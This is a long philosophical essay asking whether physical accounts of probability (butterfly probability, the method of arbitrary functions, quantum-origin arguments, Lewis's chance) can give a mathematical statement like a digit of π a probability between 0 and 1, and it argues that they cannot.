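# Can physical randomness explain the probability of a mathematical statement?

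## A coin toss and an unknown digit: two kinds of uncertainty

Probability theory assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to uncertain events or statements and gives rules for combining those numbers. Mathematicians mostly agree on the rules, but philosophers disagree about what the numbers measure. Some philosophers think probability is part of the physical world. On this view, a coin has a certain probability of landing heads because tiny differences in the toss, or random events among its particles, send it one way or the other. This idea suits coins well, but it is much less clear what it could mean for mathematical statements, which people also assign probabilities to even though no toss affects them.

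Take two questions. Someone is about to toss a coin: will it land heads? And is the millionth decimal digit of π even?

A person who has not looked up the digit will probably answer "one half" both times, for much the same reasons. The coin has two faces and nothing obvious favours either. Five of the ten digits are even, and nothing that most people know about π favours an even digit at that position. The counts in the University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places* add up to 499,748 even digits and 500,252 odd ones among the first million decimals. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that tendency from 350,757 flips, but someone who did not see which side was up before the toss has no reason to move away from one half.

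The two cases differ first in whether the result could have been different. A slightly harder flick could have made the coin land the other way, but nothing anyone does can change the digit, because it follows from the definition of π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. A determinist may object that the coin could not have landed differently either, given the exact muscle movements and air currents. The entry on logical uncertainty at LessWrong, an online forum, accepts this but argues that we can at least imagine a world in which the coin came up tails, whereas a world with different mathematical facts is hard to imagine.

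The same entry shows how this can cause trouble, using a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Suppose a bettor gives odd and even a probability of one half each. One of the two answers is false, and in classical logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. So the bettor seems to have a one-half chance of winning a billion dollars, and ought to pay up to half a billion for the bet. Nobody would accept this reasoning, but it has the same form as ordinary reasoning about coins, where asking "what would I get if it landed tails?" causes no trouble.

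The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in how a person can resolve them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a program known to an observer. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the observer has not worked that out. Somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but the observer could work out the digit by thinking alone, given enough time, or look up someone else's calculation. In practice, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, people are usually unsure both of how the world is and of what follows from that.

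### The rules for probabilities of sentences

The standard rules go back to Andrey Kolmogorov's book of 1933. Kolmogorov stated them for sets of outcomes, but there is a version for sentences, which suits mathematical statements better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives three axioms. In plain words:

1. No sentence has a probability below 0.
2. Every logical truth has probability 1.
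3. If logic rules out that two sentences are both true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their two probabilities.

A logical truth is a sentence that is true whatever the world is like, such as "the coin lands heads or it does not". The second axiom gives that sentence probability 1, and the third makes its probability the sum of the probabilities of its two halves. So the probabilities of heads and not-heads add up to 1, as do those of any sentence and its denial.

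The probability axioms don't determine the probabilities for a coin toss. They allow one half for heads and one half for tails, but they also allow nine tenths for heads and one tenth for tails. Any reason to prefer the first pair has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of tossing or the results of past tosses.

The digit differs from the coin because of the second axiom. "The millionth digit of π is odd" is not a truth of pure logic, but it follows from the axioms of arithmetic and a definition of π, and the three rules constrain the probability of anything that follows from something else. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to the probability of "A or not-B", which is at most 1. Since the probability of not-B is 1 minus that of B, the probability of A can be no higher than that of B. If A is the axioms and the definition together,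 and we give A probability 1, then everything that follows from A must also have probability 1. That includes the true statement about each digit of π, whether or not anyone has computed the digit. The rules then allow only 0 or 1 for the statement about the millionth digit, while they allow a range of probabilities for the coin.

### Physical probability and degree of belief

The axioms of probability constrain the numbers but don't determine what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy broadly distinguishes three concepts of probability. One is *physical probability*, or *chance*, which belongs to a set-up in the world, such as an atom or a coin toss. For example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and would have it even if nobody had ever heard of radium.

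Another is a person's *degree of belief*, or *credence*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident that person is. Philosophers often explain this number in terms of bets. A credence of one half in "the millionth digit is even" means, roughly, that the person regards 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is even and nothing if it is odd. This explanation has known faults; for example, a person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet on something they feel nearly sure of. But it gives "I'm at one half" a meaning that does not depend on anything in nature being random.

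The Encyclopedia's remaining concept is evidential support, which is how strongly evidence favours a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. It matters here because a credence can be good or bad. Two people may both have a credence of nine tenths, one based on evidence and the other on a hunch.

Chance and credence are easy to confuse because they often agree. While a fair coin is still in the air, a sensible person's credence in heads is one half, and many would say the chance of heads is one half too. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, it is natural to say that no chance remains, because the coin already shows either heads or tails. But a person who cannot see the coin still has a credence of one half in heads.

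Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit was never undecided. The millionth decimal of π is a 1, according to the University of Exeter, so it is odd. A reader who gave "even" a probability of one half before and trusts the university should now give it a probability close to 0, although π has not changed. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, makes a similar point about science, that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1. Both numbers can be right, since the first measures how well the evidence supports the law and the second measures its objective chance.

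On a *physical-randomness account*, physical disturbance or physical chance fixes a probability, regardless of what anyone knows. In *A Butterfly's View of Probability*, for example, Gabriel Wu defines an event's "butterfly probability" as the share of small changes to the present universe after which the event occurs. Such accounts are attractive because they make probability objective. Two people with different information about an election may have different credences, but on a physical account they are both trying to estimate the same number. The main question is whether such an account can help someone whose credence about a digit is one half.

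### Logical uncertainty and logical omniscience

*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines *logical uncertainty* as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. For example, most people don't know whether 8,051 is prime, although anyone who knows what a prime is and can multiply already has all the information needed to work it out. Learning another fact about the world would not help them.

Logical uncertainty arises in empirical science as well as in arithmetic puzzles. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implies the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Until then, he did not know what the theory implied about Mercury. The calculation justifiably made him more confident in the theory, even though he had made no new observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents the episode as a difficulty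 for the usual rule of learning, under which a person's credences should change when new evidence arrives and, as philosophers usually read the rule, only then.

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that a reasoner is already certain of every logical and mathematical truth. For example, a logically omniscient reasoner would have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues still used it as a standard case of a conjecture with much evidence and no proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,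 2026). A logically omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing about the hypothesis's truth from this proof.

No one is like that, but the usual theory of credence still makes the assumption. Its central thesis, probabilism, is that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, so a rational person's credence in a logical truth must be 1. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, applies this to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is a 2. By probabilism, the only rational credences in that claim are 0 and 1. Dogramaci calls this absurd, since a credence of one tenth seems perfectly rational for someone who hasn't done the computation. Leonard Savage had raised the same sort of example in 1967.

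Such a judgement is an intuition, but a widely shared one. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the googolth digit of π and expects them to give each possible value a probability of about one tenth. The LessWrong entry likewise treats one half as the intuitive probability that the digit is odd. The alternative, assigning a probability of either 0 or 1, is hard to follow because a person can't tell which to choose.

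### What an account of probability has to deliver

An account of probability handles logical uncertainty if it gives a justified number strictly between 0 and 1 for a fixed statement, and a rule for how thinking should change that number.

The puzzle arises only when the statement is fixed, as in "The millionth decimal of π is even," which involves no random picking. "A digit picked at random from the first million decimals of π is even" has a probability of 0.499748, by simple counting. That probability isn't puzzling, because the picking is a physical process that could have gone otherwise.

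The number also has to be justified, since anyone can write down a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that we would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the googolth digit of π is a 9. They list properties that people have wanted from good reasoning about mathematics, and two of these bear directly on the first half of the test. When a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives about 10% for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" when *n* is large. A reasoner should also avoid assigning a mathematical claim a probability of 0 or 1 without a proof. These are goals rather than results, and the first depends heavily on which claims count as similar, but they make it clearer what a justification would require.

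Thinking can change the probability that 8,051 is prime. About one in nine whole numbers of that size is prime, so a reasoner who knows only the size might start at 1/9. The number is odd, its digits add up to 14, so it is not divisible by 3, and it ends in 1, so it is not divisible by 5. Only four in fifteen whole numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and every prime of that size is among them, so the probability rises to (1/9) ÷ (4/15) = 5/12, or about 0.42. Then the reasoner notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97, and the probability drops to 0.

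The probability went from 0.11 to 0.42 to 0 without any observation of the outside world. Each step looks sensible, but the first two figures depend on treating 8,051 as an ordinary member of a group of numbers, even though nobody drew it from that group at random. An account that passes the test must either justify this or reach its figures another way.

The demand for intermediate probabilities also applies outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists "non-triviality" among its criteria for any interpretation of probability. Its example of a trivial interpretation assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. This assignment obeys all the axioms, but nobody would accept it as an account of probability, because it only relabels truth and falsehood and does not help someone who does not know which sentences are true.

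The Encyclopedia's criterion is weaker than the test for logical uncertainty. It requires only that some probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, so an account that gives one half to a coin toss meets it, however the account treats the digits of π. A defender of physical probability can therefore accept failing the stricter test and reply that the account was only meant to cover events. Anyone who has to assign a probability to a digit would then need a different theory.

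## How physical accounts assign a probability to an event

A defender who restricts physical probability to events still has to explain where an event's probability comes from. For a coin toss, there are at least three explanations. Gabriel Wu counts small changes to the whole universe. The method of arbitrary functions, which goes back to the 1880s, uses only how the coin leaves the thumb. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips trace the probability to quantum fluctuations in the thrower's nerves.

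### Butterfly probability

If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of the world today settles who wins an election next year. In *A Butterfly's View of Probability*, Wu asks what it could then mean to give a candidate a 25% chance of winning. Wu looks for an answer that does not rely on quantum randomness and would still make sense to someone who knew the position of every atom.

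Physical accounts of probability depend on chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow exponentially. When one billiard ball hits another, a small error in its direction grows by a factor of roughly the distance since the last collision divided by the ball's radius. For a ball with a radius of 3 cm that travels a metre between collisions, the error grows more than 30 times at each collision. After nine collisions on a perfect table, predicting the balls' motion would require allowing for the gravity of a person standing in the room.

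The physicist Michael Berry asked how many collisions it would take before the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe made a ball's direction completely uncertain. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) repeats Berry's argument and extends it to gases. Wu's figure for air molecules is 50 collisions, which take a fraction of a microsecond. Gravity travels at the speed of light, so a new electron at that distance would affect nothing here for billions of years, but its effects would spread quickly once they arrived. A change in the air leads to changes in weather and nerve signals, and eventually in elections.

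Wu's definition uses four ingredients:

- A *universe* is a snapshot of every particle, with its position and velocity, at one moment. U₀ is the actual universe now.
- f(U, t) is the universe that U turns into after t seconds. Determinism guarantees that there is only one.
- d(U₁, U₂) is the distance between two universes. Moving a particle, changing its velocity, and adding or deleting a particle each have a price, and the distance is the lowest total price of turning U₁ into U₂.
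- r(U) is 1 if the event has happened in U. It is 0 if the event has not happened, or if the question makes no sense there because, say, U has no Earth.

All the universes within distance E of ours form a ball of radius E around U₀. Pick one of them uniformly at random and let it run for t seconds. Then

P_E(r, U₀, t) = the probability that r(f(U, t)) = 1, for a random U with d(U₀, U) < E.

In other words, P_E is the share of the ball in which the event comes about.

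This share depends on E. Suppose the event is that a coin lands heads a month from now. If E is large, most universes in the ball have no such coin, and P_E approaches 0. If E is extremely small, a month of chaos cannot make the differences visible, so every universe in the ball has the same result as ours and P_E is exactly 0 or 1. Wu guesses that this takes a radius of about 2 to the power of −2¹⁰⁰, a decimal fraction that begins with about 4 × 10²⁹ zeros. Between these extremes, Wu expects P_E to stay nearly constant over a wide range of radii, where the changes are too small for anyone to notice but large enough for chaos to amplify. The butterfly probability is the value of P_E in that range, which Wu describes as the value it converges to as E shrinks, "before it collapses to 0 or 1".

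Wu compares this with the density of air at a point. The average density within ten metres of the point depends on how much solid matter the sphere includes. Within a centimetre or less, the density settles to a steady value. But in a sphere much smaller than an atom, it is either 0, in empty space, or about 10¹⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, inside a nucleus. When people talk about the density of air at a point, they mean the steady value.

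A proper mathematical limit could not replace Wu's vague wording. Rosenthal (2012) makes this point about a similar definition in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*. By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, as a neighbourhood of almost any starting state shrinks, the share of it that leads to a given outcome approaches either 0 or 1. So the definition has to include a minimum size, and the mathematics does not determine its exact value.

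An event's butterfly probability also depends on how soon the event will happen. Wu concedes that if a coin will land within the next second, small changes may not have enough time to affect how it lands, and then its butterfly probability is 0 or 1. So the definition may not give one half for a coin that someone is about to flip, which is the most ordinary case, though it plausibly does for a toss next month.

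Readers of Wu's essay have raised two further objections. The first is that the probability may depend on the choice of distance. Wu says the details of the distance are unimportant, but if different distances led to different steady levels, the probability would not be objective. The second is that "uniformly at random" may not be well defined. An infinite-dimensional space has no uniform distribution, and Wu has not shown that the space of universes has one. Wu suggests treating a universe of n particles as a point in a space of 6n dimensions, three for position and three for velocity per particle, and weighting by volume. But the distance lets us add particles, and each added particle adds six dimensions to the space, so the volumes are no longer comparable. Wu also suggests rounding positions and velocities to some tiny precision, which might avoid this problem, and says that in any case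 "it really doesn't matter".

Wu may be right about that. We can picture each universe near ours as a dot, black if the coin lands heads there and white if it lands tails. Wu's intuition is that chaos mixes the dots so thoroughly that no larger patterns remain, in which case almost any reasonable weighting would give the same share of black. Nobody can check this for universes, but mathematicians have worked out the same idea in detail for wheels and coins.

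### Wheels, coins and the method of arbitrary functions

Johannes von Kries described the idea informally in 1886, and Henri Poincaré gave the first rigorous example ten years later. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Poincaré held that any use of probability rests on a convention, such as giving each face of a die a probability of one sixth, and that the user must justify it. His example was a wheel with alternating red and black sections, for which many conventions lead to nearly the same answer.

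Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, considers a roulette wheel with 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide. If the croupier starts it at V degrees per second and friction slows it at a constant rate δ, it turns through V²/2δ degrees before it stops. It stops on black if that number is between 0 and 10, on red if it is between 10 and 20, on black between 20 and 30, and so on.

Suppose friction slows the wheel by 50 degrees per second every second. A wheel that starts at 360 degrees per second turns through 360²/100 = 1,296 degrees and stops on red. At 361 it turns through 1,303 degrees and stops on black, and at 362 it turns through just over 1,310 and stops on red again. The possible speeds form alternating bands of black and red, each about 1.4 degrees per second wide around these speeds.

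Suppose the croupier's speeds vary between 300 and 400, a range with 35 black bands and 35 red ones. If all speeds are equally likely, black has a probability of 0.501. If the croupier prefers fast spins, so that the likelihood rises steadily from zero at 300 to its maximum at 400, black has a probability of 0.494. Both probabilities are close to one half, even though the croupiers are very different, because the likelihood changes little from one band to the next. Black therefore gets about half the probability of nearly every neighbouring pair of bands, and so about half of the total. Faster spins make the bands narrower and bring the probability even closer to one half.

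In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Strevens separates the wheel's contribution from the croupier's. The wheel is *microconstant*, meaning that the same share of speeds leads to black within any small but not too small range. Strevens calls this share the *strike ratio*. The croupier's speeds are *macroperiodic*, meaning that their distribution is roughly flat across neighbouring bands. Together, these two properties make the probability of black almost equal to its strike ratio. The method doesn't require equal chances. If a third of the equal-sized sections were red, the strike ratio for red would be one third.

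A coin works the same way, except that two speeds matter. In Joseph Keller's model, which Gallow also presents, a coin leaves the hand with an upward speed U and a rate of rotation A. It comes back down after 2U/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and rotates by 2AU/g in that time. If it starts tails up at 2.4 metres per second, it stays in the air for about half a second, which is typical according to Science News. It then makes 18.6 turns and lands heads if it spins at 38 turns per second, but makes 19.1 turns and lands tails at 39. So if the speeds vary by ten per cent or so between tosses, the tosses spread over several bands of speeds that alternate between heads and tails, and about half of them land heads.

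Coins wobble in the air, which makes them slightly more likely to land on the side they started on. Bartoš and colleagues found that this happened in 50.8% of tosses. On a physical account, 0.508 is therefore a better value than one half for the probability that a coin starting heads up lands heads, whether or not the person betting on it knows about the wobble.

### What justifies the spread of starting conditions?

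The mechanics of the wheel do not rule out a croupier who always starts it between 360.6 and 361.9 degrees per second and so gets black every time. If we dismiss such a croupier as very improbable, we are explaining one probability by another. Rosenthal calls this worry "probabilities in—probabilities out". *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) treats it as one of the method's two main problems, the other being to justify the particular shape of the spread.

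Poincaré's result avoids the problem by taking a limit. *Less is Different* (2011) presents the result this way: the probability of red tends to 0.5 as the number of sections grows without bound, whatever the details of the spin. Similar results hold as the wheel's speed goes to infinity. But Strevens objects that people do not spin wheels above a certain speed, so it's hard to see how the behaviour of infinitely fast wheels could explain casino results. Gallow adds that a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise.

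Rosenthal's own proposal assumes no distribution over starting states. An outcome has objective probability p if, in every not-too-small region of the possible starting states, about a share p of the states lead to it. Rosenthal admits that the actual starting states could still follow an eccentric pattern, as with the croupier who always gets black, and that this pattern might be stable. We would then presumably bet on the pattern and ignore p. A more technical problem is that the share depends on how we measure regions. We could make the share of black anything we liked by measuring speed on a suitably distorted scale. Gallow answers that only reasonably natural quantities, such as ordinary velocity, belong in a true equation of motion. That seems right for wheels, but it would be harder to apply to Wu's space of universes, which has no familiar scale.

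Strevens fills the gap with facts about how fast croupiers actually spin the wheel. On his definition, the probability of black equals the strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and the actual speeds in nearly all long series of spins are macroperiodic. This probability can differ from the actual frequency of black when there is a fluke. Strevens imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 times from an urn that is half red, and by luck get red 90% of the time. On a simple frequency theory, the probability of red would have to be 0.9. Strevens uses frequencies only to establish that the starting conditions are smooth, and takes the value of the probability from the physics.

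Gallow instead takes the spread from credences that would be reasonable before any evidence. A chance is then the result of applying the true laws of motion to those credences. This makes it clear why chances should guide our beliefs, but physics alone no longer fixes the probability. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) stays closer to physics. It argues that for almost all initial states of a classical universe, long series of tosses contain about as many heads as tails. But "almost all" also presupposes a way of measuring sets of initial states.

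Gallow also describes a case in which the physics seems to give one event two probabilities. A slot machine computes each number from the previous one by a fixed rule, starting from a seed, and pays out when the number falls in a range one thousandth wide. The casino's owners took six randomly selected seeds and rolled a die to choose one. Only the third seed makes the machine pay out on the 300th pull. About 1/1000 of all possible seeds lead to a payout on that pull, but 1/6 of the possible die rolls do, and both calculations meet the method's conditions. Somebody who knows the whole story should bet at 1/6. A rule that the earlier starting conditions count doesn't explain this, because going back further, to the selection of the six seeds, gives 1/1000 again.

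### A quantum source for the spread

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, trace variation in things like the speed of a croupier's spins to quantum fluctuations in the molecules around and inside us. They argue that every successful practical use of probability to describe physical randomness has a quantum origin, and that classical probabilities are just convenient estimates of quantum ones. They use this claim to criticize cosmologists who introduce classical probabilities where quantum theory supplies none, for instance to say how likely we are to be each of many identical observers.

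Albrecht and Phillips apply the claim only to the probability of the data if a theory is true. In Bayesian statistics, a scientist judges the theory by combining that probability with a *prior*, the probability the theory had before the data came in. Albrecht and Phillips set aside priors about which theory is true as "states of mind of individual scientists", which good enough data should eventually make irrelevant.

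Their main evidence is a calculation about colliding balls. In quantum theory a ball cannot have both an exact position and an exact sideways momentum. The more precise its position, the less precise its momentum, and the further it may drift off course before the next collision. Let a be the uncertainty in position, l the distance between collisions, m the mass, v the speed and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The uncertainty in how squarely two balls meet is then

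Δb = √2 (a + ħl / 2amv).

Even the best choice of a leaves some uncertainty, and each collision multiplies it by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius. It grows as large as the radius after

n = −log(Δb/r) / log(1 + 2l/r)

collisions. From then on there is significant quantum uncertainty about which ball takes part in the next collision.

| System | Uncertainty at the start (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
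|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70 times | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 times | under 1 |
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | about 4,300 times | under 1 |

The quantum uncertainty in a billiard ball's position starts out smaller than a proton, but eight collisions are enough to make it as large as the ball's radius. For a molecule in air, the uncertainty is about 18 times the molecule's radius before any collision. The formula for the number of collisions needed breaks down in this case and gives a negative number, which Albrecht and Phillips take as a sign that all randomness in air is quantum. Albrecht acknowledges on his page *Origin of Probabilities* that their points about molecules in thermal equilibrium repeat older work, going back to 1959. They extended these points to things like coins.

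The coin argument starts with the timing of nerve signals, which varies by about a millisecond. Other researchers had argued that random changes in the number of open channels in the nerve cell can account for this. Those changes occur because the surrounding water jostles protein molecules, and according to the table, randomness in water is quantum. Albrecht and Phillips then imagine a hand that moves upwards at 5 metres per second and flips a coin, with the flip adding another 5 metres per second. An error of one millisecond in the flip changes the flight time by half a millisecond. With a similar error in the catch, the total uncertainty is about 0.7 milliseconds. They take the coin to be 1 cm across, and their formula gives a spin of about 640 turns a second, so in that time the coin makes roughly half a turn, which is enough to change heads into tails.

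But real coins spin much more slowly. *can one hear the fate of a coin* cites measurements of 36 to 40 turns per second for half-dollars and reports its own measurement of about 55 for quarters. At 40 turns per second, a coin makes only about 0.03 of a turn in 0.7 milliseconds, so errors in timing would rarely change the result. An unsteady thumb could change it, because a change of about 3% in the speed is enough to turn the coin over. But Albrecht and Phillips do not calculate how much of a thumb's unsteadiness is quantum. They call their estimate a plausibility argument and say they have no doubt neglected significant factors.

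Even if the estimate were right, it would not establish the general claim. Albrecht and Phillips argue that quantum uncertainty in water and air is "fully sufficient to account for all the fluctuations", but this does not show that it is necessary. Heads comes up in about half of the tosses because the bands are narrow, whatever makes the thumb vary, and the same would be true in a classical universe. Rosenthal also finds it implausible that every objective probability must have some link to quantum physics.

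Albrecht and Phillips discuss a possible counterexample, a computer so well engineered that quantum noise never disturbs its steps, which simulates a gas of perfect billiard balls. They reply that quantum noise still enters when somebody sets up the initial state. That reply protects the claim, but it also makes it hard to test, although they say that a single useful probability in a fully isolated system would refute it. (They consider bets on the digits of π as a candidate, and reject it.)

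In Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013), the philosopher David Papineau said that Albrecht and Phillips were probably right but that their conclusion was not terribly surprising. Gallow disagrees about coins, citing a machine built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues that controls the toss so finely that the coin always lands the way it started. Gallow concludes that quantum chance does not make the probability of heads one half. That holds for the machine, but Albrecht and Phillips locate the randomness in human nerves, and they would also expect a perfect machine to give the same result every time, according to Science News' *Rules for computing classical probabilities might depend on quantum randomness*.

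More recent work bears on whether quantum theory provides chance at all. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, agrees that small quantum events often have large effects. For example, whether a cosmic ray strikes a strand of DNA can determine whether a cell mutates. On Wallace's view, both outcomes occur, in different branches of reality, and an objective probability is the weight quantum theory gives to a branch. But this many-worlds theory is deterministic, so, as *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) stresses, it rules out chances that come from random dynamics. Its defenders have to explain why a branch's weight should count as a probability, much as Rosenthal has to explain why the size of a region should. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) proposes to explain quantum theory's own rule for probabilities with the method Poincaré used for wheels,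 which would reverse Albrecht and Phillips's order of explanation.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) doubts that quantum probabilities are relevant to everyday ones, partly because quantum probabilities need a more general theory than Kolmogorov's. For instance, the probability that an atom reaches a point through either of two slits need not be the sum of the probabilities for each slit. This is less of a problem for coins, because on Wallace's account branches that differ in something as large as a coin no longer interfere with each other, so the ordinary rules apply.

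### Chaos, smoothness or quantum theory

Wu's account needs chaos, and a coin in the air does not provide it. *Coin Tossing as a Billiard Problem* finds that a simple toss and catch is not enough for a truly random process, and that the coin has to bounce repeatedly before it loses all trace of how it started. So the chaos has to come from the rest of the world, which needs time to alter the thrower's grip or timing. The method of arbitrary functions needs only narrow bands and a smooth spread of speeds, so it works for a coin that will land in half a second, whether the laws of nature are quantum or classical. Albrecht and Phillips's account needs quantum theory and enough amplification for molecular events to affect the thrower's thumb.

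On all three accounts, heads can be practically certain when someone has put the coin in Diaconis's machine heads up, even for a spectator who knows nothing about the machine and bets at one half. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues instead that whether a system is deterministic depends on what the observer knows. Its example is a device for tossing dice whose results are predictable to anyone who knows the position of a pin.

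The accounts also differ over one-off events. Rosenthal assigns probabilities to types of experiment, because a single toss has just one starting state and so no space of starting states to take a share of. This works for coins, but an election happens once, and it's unclear which type of experiment it belongs to. Wu's definition avoids this problem because it uses the ball of universes near the actual world on a particular day, but nobody could ever calculate the result. Wu suggests that political scientists and meteorologists approximate it when they build models that leave out irrelevant details, such as the Andromeda galaxy. Rosenthal points out that people usually learn the probabilities for ordinary chance devices from observed frequencies or from symmetry, whichever account they believe.

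## What physical accounts give for a mathematical statement: 0 or 1

Physical accounts may give different probabilities for an election result, but they all give "the millionth decimal of π is odd" a probability of 1 and "the millionth decimal of π is even" a probability of 0.

### No change to the atoms changes the digit

Wu's butterfly probability comes from P_E, the share of universes within distance E of ours in which an event comes about. To use the definition for a digit, we need a test r(U) that equals 1 if the statement is true in the universe U and 0 if it is false. The rest takes four steps:

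1. Let A be "the millionth decimal of π is odd". Moving, adding or deleting particles cannot make A true or false.
2. So r(U) is the same number for every universe U. Call it c. It is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false.
3. After t seconds U has turned into f(U, t), which is also a universe, so r(f(U, t)) = c as well.
4. P_E is the share of the ball in which r(f(U, t)) = 1. That is the whole ball if c is 1 and none of it if c is 0. So P_E = c, for every radius E and every time t.

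Wu can read a steady level near one half off the graph of P_E for a coin toss next month, but the graph for A is a horizontal line at 1, with no intermediate level.

A strict reader might object to step 2, because Wu sets r to 0 in universes where a question makes no sense, and a question about π may make no sense in a universe without mathematicians. P_E would then drop below 1 at large radii. But the universes close to ours all contain mathematicians, so the level at small radii would still be 1.

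The result doesn't depend on the parts of Wu's definition that readers found doubtful. A different distance or weighting of universes might change the probability of heads, but if A is true in every universe, its share is 100% under any weighting.

Wu accepts this result. *A Butterfly's View of Probability* ends with a list of the account's weaknesses, one of which is that it can't deal with logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the millionth digit of π. Wu explains that this is because all the randomness in the account comes from physical uncertainty.

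The same list mentions coins that are about to land, which may also get 0 or 1, and past events. Wu says we cannot talk about the probability of a past event without using a snapshot from before it happened. If we use today's snapshot for a coin that landed yesterday, the universes near ours contain the same coin lying the same way up, so the share is again 0 or 1. With a snapshot from last month, the share should be one half again. For the digit, the share stays 0 or 1 however early the snapshot is, because step 2 holds for universes of any date.

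### Chance and necessity

The other physical accounts give the same answer for the same reason. The millionth decimal of π is odd at every speed a croupier might spin the wheel, so the range of speeds is a single band instead of alternating ones. In the many-worlds version of quantum theory, π has the same decimals in every branch, so the branches where the millionth decimal is odd have a total weight of 1.

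The philosopher David Lewis gives a more general argument in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He treats a proposition as a set of *possible worlds*, complete ways things could have been, and pictures the worlds as points, black where the proposition is true and white where it is false. He groups together the worlds that share a history up to now and the same laws of chance, then blurs the picture until each group has a uniform shade. The shade of the group containing our world is the proposition's present chance. For a fair coin toss, it is halfway between black and white. A mathematical truth is true in every world, so every point is black before and after the blurring, and its chance is 1.

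Lewis did not claim that every proposition has a chance, though he said that "only caution, not any definite reason to think otherwise" kept him from doing so. His assumptions still give mathematical truths a chance. He assumes that if a proposition has a chance, so does its denial, and so does any "or" statement formed from propositions with chances. So if "the coin lands heads" has a chance, "the coin lands heads or it does not" has a chance of 1. For Lewis, that proposition is the set of all worlds, and so is the truth about the millionth decimal of π, so they are the same proposition and have the same chance.

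Another argument uses the link between chance and possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* lists this link among the constraints that philosophers widely accept, and states it precisely as the Basic Chance Principle. Under this principle, a proposition with a chance above 0 at some time is true in at least one world that has the same history up to that time and where the proposition has the same chance. "The millionth decimal of π is even" isn't true in any world, so its chance cannot be above 0.

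Both arguments assume that mathematical truths could not have been false. Most philosophers grant this, but its justification is not obvious, since mathematicians rarely say that a theorem is *necessarily* true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018), in *The Necessity of Mathematics*, find the justification in the way mathematicians argue. In textbooks, mathematicians often suppose something false and work out what *would* follow, as in "Suppose there were a machine computing t." Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne define a statement as necessary if its falsity would have led to a contradiction, and they argue that this style of reasoning commits mathematicians to the necessity of every mathematical truth. Wu's account needs only the weaker assumption that rearranging atoms doesn't alter arithmetic, which even someone who thinks arithmetic could have been different can accept.

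The chance of an event usually changes over time. In Lewis's example, a person enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. The person arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. A reasoner's probability that 8,051 is prime can also change, but this can't be a change in chance, because the chance is 0 throughout.

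Salmón (2019), in *Impossible Odds*, rejects the link between chance and possibility, while acknowledging that philosophers of probability accept it almost universally. One of his counterexamples is an American roulette wheel with tape over its numbers. Of the wheel's 38 pockets, 11 have prime numbers. The ball lands on a covered number, which happens to be 26. According to Salmón, the statement "the number the ball landed on is prime" has a chance of 11/38, or about 0.29. If someone points at the tape and says "that number", the statement "that number is the number the ball landed on" is certain. Together these two statements imply "that number is prime", and a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So "that number is prime" has a chance of at least 11/38, although the number is 26, which could not have been prime.

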